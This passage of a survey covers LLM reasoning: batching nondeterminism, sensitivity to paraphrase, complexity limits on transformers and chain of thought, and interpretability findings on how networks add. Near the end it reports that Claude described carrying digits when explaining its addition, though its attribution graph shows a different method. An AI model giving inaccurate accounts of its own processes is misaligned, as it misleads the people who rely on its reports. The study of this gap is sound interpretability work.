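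A single user who needs repeatable output can slow down everybody in the same batch. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in throughput in one such case. It proposes generating text at full speed, checking it with a repeatable calculation, and going back to redo any text that doesn't match. The server then does extra work only for requests that need repeatable output.

Besides changing the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in several pieces, or reuse stored results from an earlier prompt with the same opening. Qin and colleagues tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, under these conditions. With Llama 3.1 8B, most configurations matched on every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, every configuration produced some mismatches, even when only the batch changed. Qin and colleagues then built a server and used software to check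 a proof that its scores do not depend on such conditions. The server matched on all 5,488 comparisons but was slower than the standard versions of both programs.

The most recent results suggest that making output repeatable need not slow a model down much. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. The method keeps the fast operations but fixes in advance the settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. An engineer has to tune those settings for each kind of workload to get this speed.

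Xin and colleagues also found that without such a fix, the model's answer changed on 33 of the 1,319 problems (2.5%) in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, when only how busy the server was changed. Most users can ignore a difference this small, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to reproduce a result exactly.

### Rewording the question

Determinism guarantees the same output only for identical inputs. Two wordings of the same question are different inputs, so a deterministic model may answer one correctly and the other incorrectly. A logic program avoids this if someone translates both wordings into the same formula.

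Faghih and colleagues measured the effect of rewording on 13 models, using greedy decoding and four sets of factual and mathematical questions. They had a language model write several versions of each question, then used automatic checks to discard any that changed the meaning. Average accuracy usually moved by less than 5 percentage points, but individual results were much less stable. On one set of factual questions, the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on the original wording, and the same when they scored each question by its most common result across all the wordings. Those two results differed for 23% of the questions, for example changing from correct to wrong or from wrong to no answer, but the gains and losses in correct answers cancelled out.

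Some of these changes may have other causes. Batching may still have affected the outputs under greedy decoding, but the 2.5% that Xin and colleagues found on GSM8K suggests it explains only a small part of the larger figures. A few of the new versions may also have changed the meaning. When people checked about 1,250 pairs of questions, agreement was between 92% and 98%, depending on the dataset.

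Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have exaggerated the problem by using rigid scoring that marks correct answers wrong when their format is unexpected. They gave models the same questions with 12 sets of instructions. With conventional scoring on one science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90%. When a second language model judged whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

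This is a strong objection to claims that rewording causes large swings in average accuracy, but a weaker one to the finding that individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of the answers, and for 27% of the questions, the answers to the 12 prompts did not all get the same grade.

In Faghih and colleagues' tests, larger models and models that wrote a long chain of thought were more consistent, but some inconsistency remained. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording, yet its results were inconsistent across wordings for 15% of the problems. Faghih and colleagues also asked models to reword each question before answering. On factual questions, this raised GPT-3.5's share of correct answers from 9% to 12%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers from 40% to 68%, because the model attempted many questions that it had previously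 declined.

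## How many reasoning steps can a network carry out?

A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out in one forward pass. A longer input gives the network more positions to process at once but no more layers, so the limit is the same whether a question mentions two roads or two thousand. The forward-chaining program has no such limit, because it repeats its loop until nothing new follows.

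The BERT network whose weights Zhang and colleagues set by hand used one layer for each round of forward chaining, so a long enough derivation would need a deeper network. Computer scientists have since identified problems that a network with a fixed number of layers probably cannot solve. Their results apply to every choice of weights, so better training cannot overcome these limits.

### Tracking five cups

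Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row with a coin under A. Someone swaps neighbouring cups eight times and asks where the coin is.

| Swap | Places swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | B C A E D |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | B C E A D |
| 5 | 1 and 2 | C B E A D |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | C E B A D |
| 7 | 4 and 5 | C E B D A |
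| 8 | 3 and 4 | C E D B A |

The coin ends up in place 5. Each row depends on the row above, so this method needs one step for every swap.

Several people working at once could finish sooner. Two consecutive swaps amount to a single rearrangement, which someone can work out without knowing where any cup is. Swaps 1 and 2, for example, move the cup in place 1 to place 3, the cup in place 2 to place 1 and the cup in place 3 to place 2. Four people could each combine one pair of swaps, two people could then combine those results, and one person could combine the last two.

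| Round | Swaps combined | New places of the cups from places 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, and likewise 5–6 | 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 1 | 3–4, and likewise 7–8 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 |
| 2 | 1–4, and likewise 5–8 | 4, 1, 2, 5, 3 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 5, 4, 1, 3, 2 |

The last line again moves the cup from place 1 to place 5. Eight swaps take three rounds, and doubling the number of swaps adds one round, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough sequence of swaps still needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out.

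A network can use a shortcut when there are fewer than five cups. With two cups, the coin's position depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and a network can count all the swaps at once. With three or four cups, the problem splits into a short chain of counting problems. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives a general way to build networks for such chains by stacking one block of layers for each part of the problem. The total depth is the sum of the depths of the parts, however long the input is. The shortcut does not work for five cups because they can be rearranged in ways that do not split into counting problems.

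### Circuits and complexity classes

To find out whether some other shortcut might work for five cups, researchers compare neural networks with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is made of gates wired together without loops, and each gate computes a simple function of ones and zeros, such as AND, OR or NOT. These are not the circuits that interpretability researchers look for inside a network. Gates on separate paths can work at the same time, so the number of operations that have to happen in sequence is measured by the circuit's depth, which is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

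Theorists group problems into complexity classes according to the resources needed to solve them. Three of these classes matter here:

| Class | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Circuits whose depth is the same for every input length. A gate can read any number of inputs, and "majority" gates check whether more than half of their inputs are 1. | Multiplying two numbers |
| NC1 | Circuits whose depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Each gate reads at most two inputs. | Tracking five cups |
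| P | Any method that an ordinary computer can finish in a time that grows as a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. | Deciding what follows from a set of if-then rules |

In TC0 and NC1, the number of gates can also grow only polynomially with the input length. Every problem in TC0 is in NC1, and every problem in NC1 is in P if a single efficient procedure can generate the circuits for all input lengths. Most researchers believe the three classes are different, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that even TC0 and P might be the same.

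In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC1, meaning that a circuit of fixed depth can translate any other NC1 problem into it. A fixed-depth shortcut for the cups would therefore solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that the problem is equally hard when only neighbouring objects swap places, as in the example. Working out the position of chess pieces from a list of moves is just as hard, according to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024).

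### The limit on a single forward pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in a single forward pass, when it answers immediately and cannot read its own output. They assumed that the number of layers is fixed and that the network has "log precision", meaning that the number of bits it uses to store each number grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. That is enough to identify any position in the input. Ten bits can distinguish about 1,000 positions, and 20 bits about a million.

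The proof replaces each part of the network with a circuit. Computing attention scores, averaging values and multiplying by matrices reduce to adding and multiplying short numbers, which circuits of majority gates can do at a fixed depth. Joining a fixed number of these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth.

So unless TC0 equals NC1, no choice of weights lets a transformer track five cups through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps in one pass. A similar result applies to the logic programs described earlier. Deciding what follows from a set of definite clauses is among the hardest problems in P, so unless TC0 equals P, no transformer can do it in one pass for rule sets of every size. The forward-chaining program, which is only a few lines of code, can do it for rule sets of any size.

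Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the transformer's parallel design. Processing all positions at once makes it practical to train on huge amounts of text, but it restricts how many operations can be done in sequence, each using the result of the one before. They speculate that any equally parallel design would have a similar limit.

The theorem does not establish how long an input must be before a particular model fails. It also concerns exact solutions, so a model could still answer most long problems correctly.

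Its assumption about precision matters too. Earlier proofs assumed unlimited precision, which no real machine has, to show that transformers can compute anything a computer can. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, object that even the log-precision proof assumes too much accuracy, because it has the network add up a long list exactly and round once at the end. Real chips round after each addition, which is also why batching can change a model's output. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that rounds this way and uses a fixed number of bits is limited to AC0, a class like TC0 but without majority gates. For long enough inputs, such a network cannot tell whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even. They point out that the BF16 format has no value between 256 and 258, so a model using it cannot spread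 its attention exactly evenly over 257 tokens.

### What written steps add

A model can get around the limit by writing down the order of the cups after every swap. It then needs only the previous order and the next swap to work out each new order. The first table above would serve as a chain of thought, and the model would need no more layers for 8,000 swaps than for eight. Li and colleagues explain that a written result returns to the network as input, so the next step can start again from the first layer.

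Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li and colleagues worked out how much a chain of thought adds, depending on its length. For an input of n tokens, the main results are:

| Tokens written | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Any problem that requires tracking a fixed number of states, such as the 120 possible orders of five cups |
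| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems in P |

Writing log n tokens adds so little because there are few possible chains. If each token is a 0 or a 1 and the input has 1,024 tokens, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens. A fixed-depth circuit can check all of them at once and use the one the model would have written. Merrill and Sabharwal originally proved a looser limit, which allowed that log n tokens might help a little.

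For longer chains, they showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. A Turing machine has a head that moves back and forth along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token records the machine's internal state, the symbol it writes and the direction the head moves, but the transformer never writes out the whole tape. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up the earlier movements to get the head's position, then attends to the last step when the head was there.

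Li and colleagues used a different construction, in which the model evaluates a Boolean circuit one gate at a time. The vector for each position specifies the next gate and which two earlier values it needs. Attention fetches those values, and the feed-forward network computes the result. To evaluate "x₂ and not x₁", for example, the model first writes the value of "not x₁" and then the value of the whole expression. With a chain of T tokens, the model can evaluate any circuit with T gates, although the theorem allows the weights to differ for each input length.

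With a polynomial number of tokens, a transformer can therefore do everything the forward-chaining program does. But these constructions use a somewhat idealised transformer. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, attention divides equally between the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest, whereas softmax always gives every position some weight. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical.

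Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers can solve more problems as the limit on their chain length increases. Once the limit is at least about n tokens, raising it by even a small power, such as from n to n^1.01, allows transformers to solve some problems that none could solve within the lower limit. Unlike the limits on a single pass, this result does not depend on an unproven assumption about complexity classes.

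Le and colleagues start their proof from older results, which imply that n⁹ tokens can solve problems that n tokens cannot. They then assume, for contradiction, that raising the budget from n to n^1.01 adds nothing. By adding meaningless symbols to the input, they show that the next small increase would add nothing either. Repeating the argument would eventually show that n⁹ tokens are no better than n, which contradicts the older results. The theorem proves that some problems need the extra tokens, but not that a user is likely to ask about any of them.

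Li and colleagues also tested the theory by training small transformers to combine random rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five. With written steps, even shallow networks learned the task. To test whether the extra training information explained the improvement, they trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results but did not let them read those results back. These networks still did poorly, which suggests that the benefit comes from using earlier results as input. The experiment used networks trained on correct written steps, so it does not show whether a large language model relies on the steps it writes.

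### Deeper networks and repeated layers

A network can also carry out more steps by using more layers, or by running the same layers several times before producing a token. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied looped transformers, which repeat a block of layers more times for longer inputs. They proved that, for an input of length n, about log n repetitions are enough to track any fixed number of states, including the orders of the five cups. The method resembles the one in the second table, where each round combines twice as many swaps as the one before.

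This makes repeated layers more powerful than the same number of written tokens, at least in theory. A transformer that writes log n tokens stays within TC0, but one that repeats its layers log n times can solve problems that are probably outside TC0. Theorists do not expect log n repetitions to be enough for every problem that forward chaining can solve, because some derivations seem to have no parallel shortcut.

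In an ordinary network, where every layer can have its own weights, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 4 layers for each doubling of the input length, plus 5 more. So 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps, and 80 are enough for about 262,000. The limit of fixed depth may therefore matter little for a large model on this task, provided that training finds suitable weights.

A second construction in the same paper determines whether a route exists between two points in a network of roads. A transformer with 32 layers, a realistic depth, can do this for up to 128 points, but it needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n points. For 128 points, that is about two million tokens, which is a much less realistic input length.

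To see what networks learn in practice, they trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, each up to 1,024 rearrangements long, and found the longest sequence each network could follow with at least 95% accuracy. For networks of the same width, each doubling of this length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the theory. According to the line they fitted, 12 layers can handle about 55 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310.

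Making the network wider helped much less. In six-layer networks, doubling the width added only about seven rearrangements. The theory predicts this, because a wider layer can do more at once but does not add a step to the sequence.

These networks also answered without writing intermediate steps, but they did better than one might expect from Li and colleagues' 20%. They were trained on the correct answer after every rearrangement, and some were much deeper. A network can therefore learn to track five objects through a limited number of rearrangements without a chain of thought.

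### Splitting one large choice into smaller ones

A chain of thought may do more than get around a limit on sequential steps. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, suggest that it also reduces error by replacing one choice among many answers with several choices, each among a few. This could help even on a problem that a single pass can solve.

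They begin with a classifier that learns from examples to choose one of m options. They argue that its probability of error is roughly proportional to

m^(2/d) ÷ D^(1/d)

where D is the number of training examples and d is the number of dimensions along which the inputs really vary. More options leave fewer examples of each one. They also pack the options closer together, so a small change in the input is more likely to change the correct answer.

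Suppose a question has 64 possible answers and d is 2. The error is then proportional to the number of options, and the total error of a chain is at most the sum over its steps:

| Way of choosing the answer | Relative error |
|---|---|
| One choice among 64 | 64 |
| Two choices among 8 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Three choices among 4 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| Six choices among 2 | 6 × 2 = 12 |

The first split helps a lot, but further splits soon stop helping because each step adds another chance of error. In this theory, the best number of options per step is e^(d/2), or about 2.7 when d is 2. The best number of steps is (2/d) × ln N, where N is the number of possible answers, which gives about four steps for 64 answers when d is 2. If a model already chooses between very few options at each step, writing more steps makes it less accurate.

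Nadgir and colleagues confirmed the pattern with small transformers trained on artificial problems. Chains worked best when each step had the same number of options, and unnecessarily long chains helped only when the original steps had many options. They also prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 to write shorter or longer solutions to mathematics problems, and error was usually lowest at an intermediate length.

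The evidence from the larger models is weaker, because changing the instructions can affect more than the length of a solution. For DeepSeek-V3, the researchers divided the competition problems into four groups in the way that gave the clearest signal, but the hardest group still showed no clear best length. They acknowledge that these experiments do not prove a best length exists. The formula is also very sensitive to d, and if d were 20 instead of 2, the best number of options per step would be about 22,000.

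The derivation treats an upper limit on the error as the error itself, and it assumes that the model can already identify plausible next steps. It is best read as an explanation of why splitting a problem can help and why the benefit can run out, not as a way to calculate how long a chain should be. The derivation is compatible with Le and colleagues' theorem because a longer chain can make more problems solvable in principle but also give a trained model more chances to make a mistake.

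### Representing an algorithm and learning it

Theorems about what transformers can do show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, as happened with the BERT network that Zhang and colleagues trained.

Training sometimes produces something close to the theoretical method. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that transformers trained to track rearrangements learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements in rounds, much as in the second table. Others first ruled out half of the possible orders based on whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then narrowed down the rest by combining rearrangements.

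A harder test is length generalisation, which is whether a network trained on short problems can solve longer ones. A method that works for eight swaps should work for 80, but a network may learn something that works only at the lengths in its training data. The experiments on rearrangements do not settle this, because Li and colleagues trained on each length separately, and Merrill and Sabharwal trained their networks on sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements, far longer than most of the networks could follow.

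In Goodale and Mascarenhas's tests, the network trained on the invented language failed in this way at lengths just beyond those in its training data. Circuit limits don't explain this failure, because repeating a colour nine times takes barely more computation than repeating it eight times.

One way to predict such failures uses RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to operations that a transformer can carry out. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes it as a way to identify algorithms that a transformer can implement for inputs of any length. Researchers who developed a restricted version called RASP-L conjectured that a transformer will tend to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. Transformers would then generalise better on tasks that repeat a simple operation,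 which would be another reason why written steps help. Writing down each new order of the cups repeats one simple update, while tracking them in one pass needs an elaborate procedure.

The same paper argues that transformers learn a general method for deciding whether two points in a graph are connected only if they train on the right data. It also cites findings that leading language models are almost perfect on small graphs, and that the task becomes harder for transformers to learn as graphs get larger. A network that follows a correct method can still make mistakes on individual steps, so its accuracy over long runs may fall well before it reaches any limit on what it can represent.

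## Does a network learn a rule or a set of shortcuts?

Addition is a good test of what training produces because everyone agrees on the rule. A network that adds correctly might follow a general procedure, recall stored answers, or combine many heuristics, which are shortcuts that give the right answer on many inputs without implementing the rule. Any of these can produce a high test score, so researchers look inside the network to tell them apart. They have clear answers for some very small networks but still disagree about large language models.

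### Addition on a clock face

For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Modular addition works like a clock, on which three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Here the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 50 + 80 gives 17 (130 − 113). The network received each number as an arbitrary label, with nothing to indicate that 51 comes after 50.

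From the trained weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network adds by rotation:

1. The network places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two positions into the position of the sum. They use the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
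3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 if c is correct and is smaller for every other c.
4. The network does this at five frequencies and adds up the results.

A single frequency would leave some answers nearly tied. At frequency 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn beyond the one before, so eight steps come to 112/113 of a turn, which is almost back to the start. This puts 25 almost on top of 17. The other frequencies separate them:

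| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The table counts all five frequencies equally, while the real network gives some more weight than others.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening on the network. Of the 512 neurons in its feed-forward layer, 433 mostly followed a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the matching formula did not affect accuracy. The network performed worse when they removed any of the five frequencies from its output, but its loss, a measure of its error, fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five. This is unusually strong evidence that a network has learned a particular rule, although the rule covers only the 113 numbers the network can receive.

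### From memorising to calculating

The network did not start out this way. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its test accuracy rose sharply, to nearly 100%, only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them in earlier versions. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use those frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the rotation method gradually developed, while test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy jumped over the next few thousand passes, as the network lost its memorised answers.

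Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that constantly shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers even though they were correct. Rotation needs smaller weights than thousands of stored answers do, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched from memorising to rotation. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and accuracy on training and test pairs rose together.

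Someone who tested the network after 8,000 passes would have concluded that it could only memorise, even though it had already learned much of the general method. A network can therefore score poorly even after partly learning a rule, just as it can score well by using shortcuts.

### A second algorithm for the same task

Other networks learn to add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention tended to learn the rotation method, which the paper calls the Clock. A network whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight learned another method, called the Pizza.

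The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 12 and 4 lies in the direction of 2, and the point halfway between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and every other pair that adds up to 4 also has its halfway point on the line through 2 and 8. The network can therefore find the answer by checking which slice of the circle the point falls in.

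This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

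Some networks used several imperfect copies of the Pizza method at once, and others used methods without circles. So even for a task this simple, the training data do not determine which procedure a network learns.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these differences are mostly superficial. They compare both methods to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each neuron responds to a group of possible answers close together on its circle. No single group identifies the sum, but the groups overlap at only one number. They found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, and the number of frequencies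 grew only with the logarithm of the modulus.

A network's method can also look disorderly because researchers are analysing it in the wrong way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks trained on modular multiplication, which had seemed to use almost every frequency and to have no simple algorithm. The pattern became simple once researchers arranged the numbers as powers of a single number, because the networks had reduced multiplication to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 times 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

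Small networks can also reuse what they learn. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) copied the weights of an accurate six-digit addition network into a larger network, which they then trained mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied circuits for both addition and subtraction.

### Heuristics or rotation in language models

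Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Meta's open model Llama3-8B. They used activation patching to find the components that matter for short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to produce correct answers.

Most of these neurons followed patterns that a person could describe. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and made every number in that range more probable as the answer. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues could sort 91% of the most important neurons into types like these. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many small effects that favour the right answer add up.

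To check this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Average accuracy fell from 95% to 66% on sums where that type applied, and fell less on other sums. The models still solved many of the affected sums because each sum also depends on other types of neuron. The heuristics seem to develop steadily during training. In Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published versions from throughout its training, the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

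In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They found that the models' internal vectors for the numbers from 0 to 99 approximately form a helix, a curve shaped like a spiral staircase. This helix combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They argue that the models add by rotating around these circles, much as Nanda and colleagues' small network does.

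For 36 + 59, the angles work out as follows:

| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less any full turns | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 |

The last circle would be enough if the calculation were exact, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. The other circles make those numbers easier to distinguish.

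In GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 28 layers, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring together the two numbers being added. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 compute the sum's position on the helix, and later feed-forward networks convert that position into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's internal vector with the closest point on the fitted helix, the model kept most of the information it needed for addition. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

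They showed that the model goes from the positions of the two numbers to the position of the sum, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate the calculation that gets it there.

### Two paths to 95

A third account comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose paper *Circuit Tracing* describes a method for building attribution graphs from interpretable units called features. Anthropic's researchers used the method to study how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

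The graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path deals with the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Unlike the method children learn at school, this one doesn't carry anything from the ones to the tens. It uses the rough estimate instead. The estimate can be off by a few units without affecting the answer, but an estimate of 88 would have given 85, the closest number ending in 5. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) traces most wrong digits in language models' addition to errors of this kind, in which the model adds the two digits in a column correctly but gets the carry wrong, so the digit is too high or too low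 by one.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. The attribution graph for its original answer showed no such step. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In one case, the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The model had therefore learned a sum that it could use in different contexts, even if that sum is only one entry in a table of single-digit sums.

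### Where the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues say language models do not use a robust algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do. But the two groups may partly be describing the same neurons in different ways. If a neuron responds to even numbers, Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe its response as a wave that repeats every two numbers. The response of a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be one section of a longer wave. McCracken and colleagues found that in small networks, neurons that each respond only to a group of numbers can together carry out a general method.

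Anthropic's two paths fit both descriptions. The last-digit path resembles the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, and the rough path resembles the straight line and the circle that repeats every 100. The features also work like entries in a lookup table. *Close enough?* (2026) describes earlier research that found a similar split in another model, whose feed-forward layers estimated the size of the answer while attention handled remainders.

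Researchers still dispute whether the parts fit together well enough to count as a rule. The models in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% on two-digit addition, while an exact program would score 100%. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations of GPT-J's most important neurons with wave formulas, the model kept only about 75% of the performance it had with the real activations. The remaining 25% or so could be noise or come from heuristics that the formulas don't capture.

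Errors provide some evidence. The sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons on average, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected models to fail on sums that had too few. Those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, but an imprecise rotation could fail in the same way. *Close enough?* also cites a finding that how closely a model's internal representation of the answer follows a sine wave predicts the accuracy of its arithmetic, which favours the rotation account. Stronger evidence would come from isolating the step that combines two helix positions into a third, then checking whether it also predicts which sums the model gets wrong.

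The answer may also differ between models. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), wave-like patterns appear in every language model's representation of numbers, but the finer structure depends on the training data, the network's design and how the software splits numbers into tokens. Nikankin and colleagues studied only models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token, and they warn that a model that processes numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

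Recent work does show that a language model can apply one method across several subjects. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, for example, it would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. This is less direct than the small networks' method, which handles the wrap-around in one step, but it lets the model reuse its ability to add.

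### Shortcuts in logic and multi-step problems

The best-known evidence of shortcuts in logic is a 2022 experiment with BERT by Zhang and colleagues. BERT could represent forward chaining but did not learn it from examples. They found that the trained network relied instead on statistical cues, such as the number of rules in a problem. When there are more rules, more statements tend to follow from them, so "yes" is more often the right answer. The number of rules therefore helps in guessing the answer, but it doesn't determine whether a particular statement follows. Zhang and colleagues argued that nobody could remove all such cues from a set of logic problems, because many of them arise from logic itself.

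Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied problems that combine many small steps, such as multiplying long numbers. They drew each calculation as a graph of intermediate results and gave GPT-3 extra training on such problems. Its correct answers were more likely than its wrong ones to involve parts of calculations that had appeared in this training. They concluded that the model was matching and joining pieces it had already seen, without a general method. Their evidence is a correlation, and the familiar pieces may also have been easier. GPT-3 is also several generations old.

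Later studies have found that networks can move beyond this kind of matching, depending on their training data. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained transformers from scratch to combine two facts. The networks first memorised answers, then switched to a general method, as in grokking. The switch came sooner when the training data contained more conclusions that combine facts, relative to the number of single facts. Ordinary text often contains too few of these conclusions, but adding artificial examples can make up for this. Even after the switch, the networks had trouble when the second fact had not appeared in combinations during training.

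Large language models still take shortcuts. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands can answer "Paris" without identifying France, because "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" often appear together. Pan and colleagues report that when one study removed questions that allowed such direct associations, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. Other models treated subtraction as if the order of the numbers didn't matter. This worked when the problems followed a fixed template but failed when researchers shuffled the premises.

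*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) estimated which training documents most influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. For simple mathematics problems, the most influential documents usually did not contain the answer. The same documents tended to influence answers to many problems of the same type, often because they demonstrated a method in a formula or a piece of code. This suggests that the models were not simply retrieving solutions to the mathematics problems, but a procedure learned from examples may still be incomplete or unreliable.

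### Stating a rule and applying it

A model can explain a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and reports it in arithmetic and in reasoning about relationships. Zhang attributes the failure to separate internal pathways for explanation and calculation, rather than to missing knowledge. Claude's description of how it added 36 + 59 shows a similar separation, although its answer was correct.

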